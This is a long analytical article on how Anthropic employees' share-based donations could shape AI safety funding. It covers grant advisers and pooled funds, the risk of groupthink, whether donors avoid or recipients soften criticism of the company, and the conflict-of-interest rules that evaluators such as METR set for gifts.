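Hannah starts by asking colleagues. Some of them have worked at AI safety nonprofits, and others have friends who run one. People in this circle have long talked about giving. AsiaOne reports that Amodei and another co-founder, Jared Kaplan, spent a car ride as doctoral students discussing which charitable causes do the most good. Hannah can then meet the people her colleagues mentioned at a conference or a dinner and ask how they would spend another $500,000.

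Next she reads what other donors have written. Members of the Effective Altruism Forum post yearly accounts of where they gave and why, and Coefficient's staff publish lists such as *Suggestions for individual donors from Coefficient Giving*, which also covers causes other than AI. These posts are useful because they give reasons she can check, but they also direct many readers to the same groups.

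If Hannah wants to try small grants, she can use a regranting platform such as Manifund. According to Manifund's own guide to the field's funders, *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), every proposal on the platform is public and a grant can take just days. Hannah can fund a project directly or give money to a regrantor, someone who makes grants on their own judgment. Manifund lists regrantors' past choices, which include $200,000 for the research group Forethought and $85,000 toward a feature film about humans gradually losing power to AI.

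Small grants take a lot of time, though. Manifund's users funded about 167 projects with $7.05 million in the first ten months of 2026, or roughly $42,000 each. If Hannah gives away $700,000 a year, a tenth of her money, she would have to pick about 17 projects of that size every year while working full time. That workload makes it more attractive to use an adviser or a pooled fund, which combines many donors' money and chooses the grants for them.

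### What advisers and pooled funds offer

The figures below come mostly from Manifund's guide, which warns that many of them are best guesses.

| Organization | What a donor gets | Smallest donor it seeks | AI safety money moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | A custom list of grants, and help judging others | $250,000 a year | $409 million in 2025; $1 billion expected in 2026 |
| Longview Philanthropy | Personal advice, or a place in a private fund | $1 million a year for advice; $100,000 for a fund | $60 million in 2025; aimed for $200 million in 2026 |
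| Lightcone Commons | Recommendations from a panel of part-time evaluators | About $50,000 a round | About $45 million expected in its first round |
| Manifund | Public proposals and a choice of regrantors | None listed | $7 million in 2026, to 1 November |

Coefficient Giving is by far the largest of these advisers. In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (September 2026), the head of its AI safety grantmaking said it was on track to commit over $1 billion to the field that year, so its large promise to GiveWell doesn't seem to have reduced its AI safety funding. Most of Coefficient's money still comes from Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. But donors other than their foundation, Good Ventures, gave over $200 million through Coefficient in 2025, across all causes, and its team for working with such donors grew from two people to ten. Berger told the Chronicle of Philanthropy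 that Coefficient tries to be "more opinionated" than other philanthropic consultants about where a dollar does the most good.

Longview Philanthropy, founded in 2018, mainly designs giving plans for very rich donors. Donors who don't want a plan can contribute to a private fund and let Longview's staff choose the recipients. Its Frontier AI Fund raised $20 million in its first nine months and paid $11.1 million of it to 18 organizations, an average of about $600,000 each.

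Lightcone Commons, which started in July 2026, has 15 evaluators instead of a permanent grantmaking staff. They include the bloggers Scott Alexander and Zvi Mowshowitz, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Donors pay a 5% fee on top of their grants.

Which of these services donors can use depends on how fast they give their money away. At 10% a year, Hannah would give $700,000, enough for Coefficient but not for Longview's personal advice. At 20%, she would qualify for both. Victor, the later hire, has about $1.75 million to direct. At 10% a year, he could join a Longview fund but would not meet Coefficient's threshold.

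People who give from an ordinary salary now have fewer options. Longview Philanthropy's *Emerging Challenges Fund* took gifts of any size, and more than 2,000 donors supported over $3.5 million of grants, or roughly $1,750 per donor. Longview is closing the fund to concentrate on major donors. That makes sense for Longview, since two donors like Hannah could match the fund's four years of grants in about three years. An engineer with $2,000 to give now has to look elsewhere, such as to a similar fund that Giving What We Can still runs.

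### Why it helps to know the people

AI safety research is hard to judge from a written application. An engineer who works with large models every day can tell whether a proposed test would catch a dangerous ability, and may know whether the applicant finishes projects. An outsider at a general-purpose foundation would need months to learn either.

Knowing the field also helps funders back groups that don't yet have a track record. When MATS got its first grant, it was a side project of students linked to a Stanford group, and its first cohort had five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. MATS now trains around 100 people at a time. But Berger picked this success from over a decade of grants, so it doesn't show how often the funder's early grants fail.

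Donors who trust their own knowledge can also decide quickly. Coefficient approved $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman to help him set up an AI safety institute, 12 days after first speaking with him. By contrast, Schmidt Sciences closed an open call for AI safety research on 17 May 2026 and planned to decide in the summer, but had announced no winners by 1 November. Tsimerman had little need for a personal recommendation because he has a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, whereas an unknown researcher in Nairobi would probably have waited longer.

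### What a small circle can miss

Few people vet AI safety grants relative to the money available. A Coefficient grantmaker wrote in a May 2026 recruiting post, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, that dozens of philanthropists hoped to spend tens of billions of dollars within several years, and that most of this money depended on a tiny number of advisers. A new hire would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year.

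Some readers doubted that a shortage of grantmakers was the real problem. One, who had worked as a temporary grantmaker for another fund, named five established groups that could each use another $10 million. The grantmaker replied that some groups wanted money from other sources, some didn't meet Coefficient's standards, and others were waiting for someone with time to review them. Another reader noted that the young graduates whom the grantmaker had cited as successful hires all came from Harvard or Oxford. If the few people who vet groups have such similar backgrounds, they could easily overlook the same things.

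Friendship and technical knowledge don't prevent large mistakes either. Open Philanthropy knew the people involved unusually well when it gave OpenAI, then still a nonprofit, $30 million in 2017. One commenter on the recruiting post called the grant "fairly terrible with the benefit of hindsight", though others in the field might defend it because the money also bought a board seat.

Transformer's deeper worry is groupthink. Many of the nonprofits that monitor AI companies employ people who largely share the outlook of Anthropic's staff. They tend to think that very powerful AI could arrive soon and cause a catastrophe, and that careful technical work can reduce the danger. If Anthropic's employees give these nonprofits billions of dollars, that outlook will gain influence over research and policy, apart from any bias from owning Anthropic shares. People who think the main problem is something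 else, such as surveillance or the treatment of workers, have no comparable group of newly rich contacts who could fund their work.

This argument is right about the risk but overstates how uniform the circle is. Yudkowsky wants governments to stop the development of superhuman AI, while many of Anthropic's safety researchers are helping to build more powerful models. He and these researchers go to some of the same parties and agree about the size of the danger, but they disagree about almost everything else. A donor who listened to both would hear real disagreement about what to fund, but would be much less likely to hear from someone who thinks the danger is exaggerated.

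### Whether new donors add judgment or only money

In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), Coefficient Giving called for more independent funders. It acknowledged that it and Good Ventures supplied a large share of the field's money, and said that others could "correct our blind spots and make new bets". As an example, it said it had been slow to see that better AI models had made technical safety research more productive, while a smaller fund, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, was already paying for such work. Coefficient's technical safety giving then rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025.

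Coefficient still dominates AI safety funding, though less than before. Based on the sum of Manifund's figures, it supplied about 72% of the listed funders' AI safety money in 2025 and expects to supply about 54% in 2026. These totals mix grants with targets and count some money twice. Without the OpenAI Foundation, which has not yet published a list of its AI safety grants, Coefficient's 2026 share would be about 62%.

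But the same article invites donors who give at least $250,000 a year to take Coefficient's advice. Transformer objects that new donors won't correct Coefficient's blind spots if they let Coefficient decide for them. Suppose, for example, that five funders each have a 60% chance of wrongly rejecting a good project. The chance that all five reject it is about 8% if they judge it independently (0.6⁵ ≈ 0.08), but 60% if they all follow one adviser with the same error rate.

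Real funders read the same forums and talk to each other, so the true figure would be somewhere in between. Deciding independently also makes it more likely that someone funds a harmful project. If each of the five funders would wrongly fund such a project 10% of the time, the chance that at least one does so is 41% when they decide separately and 10% when they share an adviser. Independent judgment is therefore most valuable for work that might fail but is unlikely to do damage, such as a new interpretability method for explaining what happens inside an AI model. It is riskier for a political campaign that could discredit the whole field.

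Coefficient can partly answer the objection. Its staff sometimes like projects that Good Ventures won't fund, such as some conservative groups working on AI policy, and can recommend those to outside donors. Some nonprofits also want only a minority of their budget to come from Good Ventures, so a dollar from Hannah can let them accept another dollar from Moskovitz and Tuna. For these reasons Coefficient estimates that its recommendations to outside donors do two to five times as much good per dollar as Good Ventures' own marginal AI safety grants. Coefficient is judging its own advice in an article meant to attract donors, but the reasoning is sound. Hannah's money would fund things that Good Ventures' money doesn't, though it still wouldn't go to a project that Coefficient's staff had misjudged or never heard of.

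In 2026 Moskovitz, the field's largest donor, put $29 million into a grant round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund. A separate set of part-time evaluators recommends that fund's grants, so Coefficient's staff didn't choose the recipients. Hannah could similarly give most of her money on Coefficient's advice and a fifth through evaluators who often disagree with Coefficient.

### Whether distant groups lose out

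Earlier Silicon Valley donors gave mostly outside their region. Hoodline's *Silicon Valley Billionaires Shower The World With Cash, Snub Their Own Backyard* (2025) reports that they gave more than $1.5 billion in a year. About 79% of it left the region, and 8.6% went to groups serving the two counties at its center. The local share had been only 3.9% the year before. Alex Shoor, who runs a local housing group that has had to cut back, complained that this pattern makes it nearly impossible for ordinary people to live there.

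So rich engineers are willing to send money far away. This only slightly eases the concern that AI safety donors will fund their acquaintances, who may live in Oxford or Washington. No one has published a breakdown of AI safety grants by the recipient's location or by whether the donor already knew the recipient. Individual examples are mixed. Coefficient has funded think tanks in Washington, and Founders Pledge, another adviser, gave $63,000 to an evaluation group that the University of Edinburgh helps to host. But BlueDot Impact, which trains people for AI safety work, moved its headquarters to San Francisco in 2026.

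The Astralis Foundation, with staff in Britain, Sweden and the United States, specializes in supporting AI safety work far from the Bay Area, in Europe and Asia, but it doesn't accept money from major AI companies or their employees. Transformer had named it as a likely beneficiary of donations from Anthropic's staff.

Coefficient's staff think the main shortage is of good applicants. *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* says that funders receive no promising applications for most of the work they would like to see, including policy work in many neglected countries. Open calls suggest that many people outside the usual networks want to apply. *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Teams* (Griffin, 2026) reports more than 800 applications from 42 countries to a British government program, which funded 60 projects in eight countries. Both claims can be true,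 because a university team with a good research idea may not want to start the policy organization that Coefficient is looking for.

A smaller open call better shows what an individual donor could do. In 2026 grantmaking.ai, a project housed at Manifund, received 581 applications for $1 million. Its reviewers endorsed 91, and the money funded 33 projects at an average of about $30,000, so at least 58 endorsed projects got nothing from that round. Funding those 58 at the same average would have cost about $1.76 million, almost exactly what Victor can direct with his match.

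## Whether donors paid by the AI industry fund its critics

PauseAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) both campaign to halt advanced AI, and no published gift to either seems to come from anyone identified as an AI company employee. This is only weak evidence that employees avoid such groups, because many donors never publish their gifts and most of Anthropic's staff can't yet give most of their shares. There is somewhat better evidence on how AI safety groups behave, since the leaders of several publicly attacked Anthropic the day before its IPO.

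Critics of industry money make three claims that need different evidence.

| Claim | How it would happen | What would confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Donors avoid groups that would slow or stop their employer | Employees would lose money, friends or a sense of purpose if those groups succeeded | AI company employees give these groups less than equally worried donors without AI shares do |
| Recipients soften their criticism to keep donors | Groups fear losing gifts they have or hope to get | A group criticizes a company less once its staff start giving |
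| The public distrusts recipients whatever they do | People judge a group by its funders and ignore its work | People trust the same good report less when they learn who paid for it |

One claim can be true while the others are false. For example, Anthropic's staff could refuse to fund PauseAI without affecting what METR publishes, and METR could lose the public's trust even if it hadn't softened anything it published.

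### Whether donors avoid groups that would stop their employer

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum predicted that donors from the AI industry would be "hesitant to bite the hand that feeds them" and would mostly fund charities that suit their interests. Transformer, which quotes the comment, also expects little money from Anthropic shares to reach PauseAI, MIRI or Evitable, which the AI researcher David Krueger founded. It expects more to go to model testing, alignment research and moderate policy work, all of which can make Anthropic look responsible. But it also expects little to go to groups that want less regulation, such as the Abundance Institute, so it does not predict that staff will fund whatever raises the share price.

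Plain financial self-interest is a poor explanation for why industry donors would avoid PauseAI. Suppose Hannah, the early Anthropic employee, gives away half of her shares and keeps the other half, worth about $1.75 million. She is considering a $100,000 gift to a group that campaigns for a pause, and a pause would halve the share price. If her gift raises the chance of a pause by one in 100,000, her expected loss on the shares is about $9. If it raises the chance by one in 1,000, the expected loss is still under $900.

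An employee's beliefs and colleagues probably influence her donations more than the value of her shares does. People who think Anthropic should stop are less likely to join the company and more likely to leave. The researcher Jacob Coxon quit over safety in September 2026. City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could 'kill all humans'* quotes Coxon as saying that people at Anthropic understand the stakes but "believe no one else will act responsibly". An employee who believes this will think that a campaign against Anthropic does harm, whatever her shares are worth.

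Many of these employees still want AI development to slow down. City AM reports that more than 1,000 AI workers, including Dario Amodei and Jared Kaplan, backed an international effort to develop ways of slowing it. By late July 2026, 533 of the 1,134 signatories worked at Anthropic, equal to about a tenth of its current staff. They may be more willing to fund a group that wants all companies to stop together, as MIRI does, than one that protests outside Anthropic's office. However, signing a statement is a much smaller commitment than donating.

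*OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's* (Pho and Waldron, 2026) reports that 16 OpenAI employees gave $86,000 to Alex Bores, a congressional candidate who supported AI safety laws, while a political network funded by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, spent $6 million against him. These employees were willing to oppose their employer's leaders in public, but the laws they supported would have regulated OpenAI rather than shut it down.

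### Holly Elmore's accusation

The sharpest accusation of bias is against the foundation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, approached it in 2023 about advocacy for a pause in AI development. In *Thoughts on my relationship to EA* (2025), she writes that its staff gave "nonsensical reasons" for not exploring the idea, and that they did so "because they serve Anthropic's interests".

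Open Philanthropy had conflicts of interest. In 2023 its main funders, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, had not yet moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit, and its co-founder Holden Karnofsky was married to Daniela Amodei. Elmore also accuses effective altruists of staying away from protests and then citing the small turnout as a reason to dismiss the pause movement.

But Elmore offers no document or witness showing that Anthropic's interests were the reason. One reader suggested that people simply disagree about how well a protest movement would work and how much useful safety research can happen inside AI companies. Elmore thinks the disagreement is much deeper, because effective altruists assume that AI safety requires good relations with the companies.

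Some other grant decisions also fit poorly with the accusation. By early 2025, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, Good Ventures, had stopped funding MIRI, as Elmore's theory would predict, but it had also stopped funding many Republican-leaning think tanks, many think tanks outside the United States, and work on whether AI systems could be sentient. It is hard to see how all of those cuts would help Anthropic. Private foundations also face tight legal limits on funding lobbying. Open Philanthropy could have had both a conflict of interest and honest doubts about a pause, and nobody outside could tell which led to the refusal.

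Even if Elmore is right about Open Philanthropy, we can infer little from that about Anthropic's employees. They don't give through a common grants committee, and an engineer who disagrees with colleagues can donate without their approval.

### What the published gifts show

The Manifund page of PauseAI US lists a $90,000 gift from around the end of 2024 and several much smaller ones, but it doesn't show where the donors worked. The $90,000 gift made up most of the $100,000 that the group withdrew from the platform at about that time, so its largest supporter there could have been an engineer, and the page wouldn't show it.

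Employees who fund their employer's opponents have a good reason to stay anonymous. Much of the money available to PauseAI UK comes on the condition that the donor is never publicly named. Some donors might ask for this because they work at an AI company and fear retaliation. The donations that would best rebut the accusation of bias are therefore among the least likely to become public.

A clearer case involves an investor, Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. He is the main funder of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which has given money to PauseAI US. Tallinn also led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021, so one of the company's early backers has probably helped pay for a campaign to stop it. A large stake in Anthropic therefore doesn't prevent someone from funding its opponents, though this is easier for Tallinn, who was already rich and never worked there, than it would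 be for an engineer who sees colleagues every day.

Groups like PauseAI US also need so little money that they could be funded even if donors were strongly biased against them. When Elmore wrote, PauseAI US had three staff and a projected budget of $440,000, and it hoped to raise $1 million in 2026. If 1% of the $70 billion in employee pledges and matching shares went to such groups, and a tenth of that was paid out each year, they would get $70 million a year. Hannah alone could cover the $1 million target for seven years.

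The critics' argument about proportions is stronger. If Anthropic's staff gave $2 billion a year to technical research and $20 million to pause campaigns, the campaigns would have more money than ever, but nearly all the new jobs would be in technical research. A young person who wanted to work on AI safety would see 100 times as much money behind one view of the problem as behind the other, and might reasonably conclude that the experts had settled the question.

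A researcher could test whether employees avoid funding critics by comparing donations from Anthropic engineers with those from equally worried engineers at a company such as Apple. MIRI would be a good recipient to study because, unlike a lobbying group, it should qualify for Anthropic's match, so the lack of a match couldn't explain a low figure. If Apple engineers gave MIRI 10% of their AI safety money and Anthropic engineers gave it 2%, that would be strong evidence of avoidance. A firm that runs donor-advised funds could publish these totals by employer without naming donors.

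### What employees say about their own bias

After Carlsmith wrote about leaving Open Philanthropy for Anthropic, readers discussed whether owning shares biases a company's staff. One Anthropic employee replied that their shares had little effect on their decisions. The employee had pledged half of their equity to charity, the most the company matches, and described the pledge as legally binding. When they argued inside Anthropic for changes that would cost it money, they didn't notice thinking about their shares. They thought living in Berkeley or San Francisco affected people's views at least ten times as much as owning shares did.

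Another reader objected that people often don't know what influences them, so failing to notice a bias is poor evidence that it isn't there. The employee agreed that outsiders had no reason to take their word for it.

The employee also pointed out that giving away shares doesn't remove the reason to want Anthropic to succeed, because the donated shares will pay for causes the donor cares about. Even an employee with no shares would have almost as much reason to want this, since colleagues' shares will fund many of the same causes. Every 1% fall in Anthropic's share price shrinks the pool of pledges and matching shares by about $700 million, so even a completely unselfish donor could oppose a pause.

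Leif Wenar argues that tech workers should improve the industry they know best. His argument doesn't require them to be unbiased. An engineer who has seen a safety test become a formality can pay someone to design a better one, even if she also hopes her shares go up. But her expertise is much less useful for deciding whether the industry should continue. Wenar told Transformer that paying people to hold you accountable always carries risks. He doubts that AI companies can resist competitive pressure unless something holds the whole industry accountable.

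### Whether recipients soften their criticism

A nonprofit may soften its criticism even if no donor threatens it. Suppose the director of a testing group has drafted a report that criticizes Anthropic, and she knows that a dozen of the company's engineers may give her group $3 million next year. They might admire a harsh report, but she can't be sure, so she cuts a paragraph and the engineers never find out.

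Anthropic's safety policy recommends that outside bodies with no financial interest in Anthropic review companies' safety claims. According to Transformer, Karnofsky, who led the policy's 2026 revision, acknowledged that many Anthropic employees have social ties to the AI safety community and "could be a major source of donations" for potential reviewers.

*EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes how this could happen without anyone intending it. Effective altruists joined AI companies out of concern about AI safety, and those who became rich there now give to effective altruist organizations, including some that evaluate the companies. Each step looks reasonable on its own, and a donor who judges a group only by its cost-effectiveness may never ask whether it is independent.

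A group that softened its criticism might stay silent about Anthropic, criticize OpenAI more harshly for the same behavior, or propose laws that Anthropic could follow more easily than its rivals could. Groups would be most tempted to do this in late 2026, when thousands of employees were about to be able to give and had not yet chosen all their recipients.

Yet on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, critics released *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses Anthropic of racing to build the self-improving AI it warns about and quietly weakening its safety pledges. "Anthropic is not a safe AI company," it concludes. The signers include the heads of MIRI, PauseAI US, PauseAI Global and ControlAI, along with Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety. The center announced in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) that it had joined the coalition as an organization.

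The statement disproves the broad claim that AI safety groups won't criticize Anthropic. But it is weak evidence about groups that expect large gifts from Anthropic's employees. PauseAI probably expected almost nothing from them, so it had little to lose by signing. Nobody has published what any of the signers' organizations stood to lose.

The prominent signers listed on the statement's website include nobody identified with METR or Epoch AI. Caution about money could explain this, but other explanations are also plausible. A group that tests Anthropic's models may need to keep its access and appear neutral, or its staff may think the statement is wrong.

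METR's published work is better evidence than its absence from a list. In November 2026, METR wrote in its review of Anthropic's August risk report that the company had understated how much its AI research was accelerating. METR had already raised questions about risk report methods, which Mowshowitz (2026) covered in October in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. A compromised evaluator would leave out this kind of criticism. But METR refuses money from AI companies and their executives and has declined other gifts to protect its impartiality, so its behavior is better evidence about the influence of friendships and foundations than about that of staff donations.

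The lock-up ends for most Anthropic employees by May 2027, so researchers could directly test whether employees' donations soften criticism of the company. They could collect what 30 AI safety groups publish about Anthropic and OpenAI in the year before and the year after, hide the company names, and ask readers to score how critical each passage is. If groups that accept gifts from Anthropic employees became milder about Anthropic but not about OpenAI, while groups that refuse such gifts didn't change, the donations would be the likely cause.

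### What studies of drug and tobacco money found

*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) compares funding for AI evaluators with tobacco and drug companies' funding for research. Studies of those industries have measured how research results differ by funding source.

For drug research, Bak-Coleman links to *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), a review from Cochrane, an organization that pools medical evidence. The review combined 75 papers that compared studies sponsored by makers of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that the product worked and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favorable overall conclusion. If 50 of 100 independent studies found that a drug worked, about 64 of 100 sponsored studies would.

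Poor methods don't seem to explain the difference, because the sponsored studies did about as well as the others on most standard checks and better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who got which treatment. The bias probably came from choices that these checks miss, such as comparing a new drug with a weak rival or leaving a disappointing trial unpublished.

The difference was far larger in research on passive smoking. *Why review articles on the health effects of passive smoking reach different conclusions* (Barnes and Bero, 1998) examined 106 reviews of the evidence. Of the 31 by authors with ties to the tobacco industry, 29 concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 10 of the other 75. Reviewing evidence leaves more room for judgment than running a drug trial, as does assessing whether an AI model is safe enough to release.

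Neither result proves that money changed anyone's mind. Tobacco companies could seek out and hire scientists who already doubted the danger of smoking. Similarly, if Anthropic's employees fund groups they already agree with, those groups will sound friendlier to Anthropic than others do, even if none of them has changed its tone. Tracking the same groups over time is therefore better than comparing different groups.

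Personal gifts also differ from corporate grants in how much control the donor has over the research. A drug company that funds a trial often designs it, holds the data and influences what gets published, while an engineer who recommends a grant from a donor-advised fund usually does none of these things.

Employee donations also come from more people than a company grant does. Suppose a testing group gets $1 million a year from an AI company and publishes a report that embarrasses it. The company can cancel the whole grant. If the money had instead come from 20 of the company's engineers, each giving $50,000 a year, and two stopped giving because the report offended them, the group would lose $100,000 a year. More might stop if the engineers discussed the report with each other, but some might give more because they admired it.

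Anthropic's match makes staff gifts harder to distinguish from corporate grants, because the company supplies up to three-quarters of the money. Nobody has measured the effect, but staff gifts probably still bias a recipient less than a corporate grant of the same size, because the company can't easily punish the recipient for one critical report.

### Whether the public will distrust recipients anyway

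Bak-Coleman's argument is mainly about trust. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of 12 research organizations, published an open letter in 2026 on how outside evaluators should work inside AI companies. The letter said they should be "meaningfully independent". Bak-Coleman mapped the ties between the forum's members, AI companies and funders, and found that billionaires invest in the companies and also fund charities that fund the evaluators. Staff move between the evaluators, companies and funders. The map covers billionaires and foundations, and includes almost nothing about gifts from ordinary employees.

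Bak-Coleman argues that independence depends on what a reasonable outsider would think, a standard close to one in METR's own conflict-of-interest policy. Bak-Coleman doesn't claim to have caught an evaluator changing a result, but asks how people would feel if BP and Shell's investors funded a charity that funded a pollution watchdog. Most people would be suspicious of the watchdog, even if its scientists were honest. Moving an investor's shares into a charity wouldn't reassure them much.

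One of Bak-Coleman's main examples is less convincing. Guidelight AI Standards, a forum member, has a chief executive who previously worked at OpenAI and Longview Philanthropy. But its other co-founder, Steven Adler, also a former OpenAI employee, is among Anthropic's harshest critics. Adler told Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, that many researchers believe Anthropic is "the most likely company to get everyone killed". Readers can use job and grant histories to look for possible bias, but not to tell which way someone will lean. OpenAI is also a rival of Anthropic, so a suspicious reader might consider Adler's past job there another conflict of interest.

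Bass (2026) describes METR as "on Anthropic's payroll" because the foundation Good Ventures, according to Bass, holds more than $7 billion of Anthropic stock and funds organizations that support METR. In September 2026, the Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) likened evaluators such as METR to what it calls the "censorship industry". METR has faced both attacks despite its donation policy.

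Some critics accuse the same network of the opposite bias. In *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, Wang (2026) alleges that effective altruists used charities, researchers and political committees to build public support for a slowdown. Elmore thinks their most powerful funder blocked a pause to help Anthropic. Bass tries to explain both claims by arguing that warnings about AI advertise Anthropic's products and bring regulation that the company can control. On that theory, a nonprofit helps Anthropic whether it warns about AI or keeps quiet, so nothing it could say would count in its favor.

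In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) disputes the idea that companies invented the danger of AI as a marketing trick. Alexander cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company ties, in which over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad. Many AI company leaders also gave the same warnings before they had companies. This is a good answer to that idea, but it doesn't show whether a particular nonprofit would publish bad news about Anthropic.

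None of these writers shows what the general public thinks, and there seems to be no survey on whether gifts from AI company staff reduce trust in a nonprofit. The closest good evidence comes from medicine. For *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures*, Kesselheim and colleagues (2012) sent descriptions of invented drug trials to US doctors, 269 of whom replied. The researchers randomly varied how well each trial was designed and what the description said about funding.

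When doctors were told that a drug company had paid for a trial, the odds that they would be willing to prescribe the drug were about a third lower than when they were told nothing about funding. The drop was similar for well-designed and badly designed trials, so good design didn't remove the suspicion. But a well-designed trial still had about three times the odds of persuading a doctor that a mediocre one had.

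Industry funding may similarly reduce trust in AI evaluators, though careful work can outweigh this effect. The loss of trust could be larger among the general public than among doctors, because few people can judge a test of an AI model as well as doctors can judge a trial. It could be smaller for gifts from individual engineers than for company money. A simple experiment could test this by showing people the same evaluation of Claude and telling different groups that it was funded by Anthropic, by Anthropic's employees, or by a foundation without AI shares.

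### What refusing the money would do

A nonprofit that turns down gifts from Anthropic's employees may become more dependent on Good Ventures, which also has a stake in Anthropic. Suppose a group with a $5 million budget gets $2 million from the employees, $2 million from Good Ventures and $1 million from other donors. If it refuses the employees' money and can't replace it, Good Ventures' share of its budget rises from 40% to 67%. It also loses 40% of its income, so it can do less of the work that made its independence valuable.

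Some groups have more reason than others to refuse donations from people paid by the AI industry. Readers can check the methods of a group that only publishes research. An evaluator that decides whether a model has passed a safety test asks people to rely on its judgment, so suspicion about its donors would harm it more. PauseAI might gain credibility from an Anthropic engineer's gift, because the engineer would be funding opposition to their own employer.

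Bak-Coleman notes that the plan to place evaluators inside AI companies borrows from nuclear safety, where government inspectors work at power plants. In the United States, the nuclear industry funds most of its regulator's budget through compulsory fees, so a plant owner can't withhold the money when an inspector finds a fault. A similar fee on AI companies could fund evaluators whose income wouldn't depend on whether Anthropic, its employees or its investors liked their reports.

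## Rules that AI safety organizations set for gifts from AI company staff

METR refuses donations from anyone who works at a frontier AI company (a developer of the most capable models). AVERI, a think tank that promotes outside audits of those companies, accepts donations from their non-executive staff. Epoch AI and FAR AI, a research nonprofit, have no published rule on such gifts, though the largest ones from Anthropic's employees may begin in spring 2027. Refusal makes most sense for groups that judge AI companies from confidential evidence, because outsiders can't check their work. Other groups would probably do better to accept the money openly and limit how much comes from any one company's staff.

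### Which donors each group turns away

METR has tightened its rule at least twice. *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, by METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, describes an early version that allowed gifts from AI company employees as long as they supplied less than half of METR's funding and weren't senior decision-makers. In March 2026 METR told Transformer that it also refused money from people it worked with directly on major decisions about risk, and was usually stricter in practice. METR now rules out any donation "made by or at the direction of" a frontier AI company employee.

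The second half of METR's phrase covers grants from donor-advised funds. When Hannah, the early Anthropic employee, recommends a grant from her account, the charity that runs the account is legally the donor, so a ban on gifts "from employees" might not cover the grant.

The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which funds reporters and publishes Transformer, takes no corporate money from frontier AI developers and doesn't currently accept personal donations from their employees. It also refuses anonymous gifts above $10,000, according to its fundraising page, *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*.

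| Organization | Money from AI companies | Gifts from current staff | Donor-advised funds | What it discloses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Refuses cash, uses free model access | Refuses all | Refuses if an employee directs the gift | Many funders' names, without amounts |
| Tarbell Center | Refuses | Refuses all | No specific rule | A list of funders |
| AVERI | Has had offers of free model access | Accepts from non-executives | No specific rule | Names of most funders, but not of AI company staff |
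| Epoch AI | Accepts paid work | No published rule | Accepts | Donors of $70,000 or more, nearly all with amounts |
| FAR AI | At most 10% of revenue | No published rule | No specific rule | The share of revenue from consulting for AI developers |
| Center for AI Safety, MIRI | No published rule on staff gifts as of March 2026 | Same | Same | Same |

FAR AI's 10% limit is part of the consulting policy in *We are committed to transparency*. It applies to AI developers and charities acting on their behalf, but not to personal donations from the developers' employees.

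METR's and Tarbell's rules cover employees but not former employees. Someone who left Anthropic in 2025 with $20 million of shares could apparently give to METR, while a new hire with no vested shares could not. The former employee would lose far more money if a METR report lowered the share price. METR could fix this by asking large donors whether they own shares in an AI company as well as where they work.

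The scope of "frontier AI company" is also unclear. An engineer on Google Maps technically works for one but has nothing to do with Google's AI safety decisions. Tom, the Apple engineer, can probably still give to METR, since few people consider Apple a frontier developer.

Epoch AI relies on disclosure instead. Its *Funders* lists three people who gave through donor-advised funds, including Jaan Tallinn, who gave $600,000. Coefficient Giving has given about $47.8 million since 2022, roughly 96% of the money from donations with a listed amount. The other listed amounts add up to $2.2 million, so one $2 million gift from an Anthropic employee would almost double that total.

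Epoch AI also does paid work for Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI, so it would be odd for it to refuse $5,000 from an OpenAI engineer. When choosing partners, it asks whether it will have full editorial control over anything it can publish. That control keeps a client from editing a finished report, but it can't stop an author from softening criticism of the client in the first draft.

### Why evaluators face the hardest case

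Other researchers can find mistakes in a published experiment by repeating it, but they often can't check a safety review this way because the reviewer has seen things that the company won't publish.

The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has the company send an outside reviewer a nearly complete copy of its risk report and ask for public comments within 30 days, including on whether the public version omits too much. A review is required when a report covers a model past Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research and omits information that a reasonable outside researcher would consider important. Readers of the public version can't judge the missing parts, so they have to trust the reviewer.

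The July version keeps the February requirement that a reviewing organization have no financial interest in Anthropic. This also applies to the people who do the review and everyone above them in their organization. They also can't be relatives, romantic partners or housemates of anyone at Anthropic. In April Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to approve the company's choice of reviewers.

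The policy doesn't mention donations from staff. A reviewer could receive $2 million from a close friend at Anthropic and still meet those minimum conditions, because a cash gift isn't a stake in the company and friends aren't on the list. The trustees could still reject that reviewer under the policy's more general rule that reviewers should have no conflicts of interest.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the February rewrite, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that "no equity in Anthropic" isn't a high enough standard for reviewers, who should lack any connection that could be a conflict "in reality or perception". That is hard to achieve because, as he acknowledges, the nonprofits best able to do the reviews may have friends and future donors at Anthropic. He also doubts that government agencies would want to comment publicly on one company's practices.

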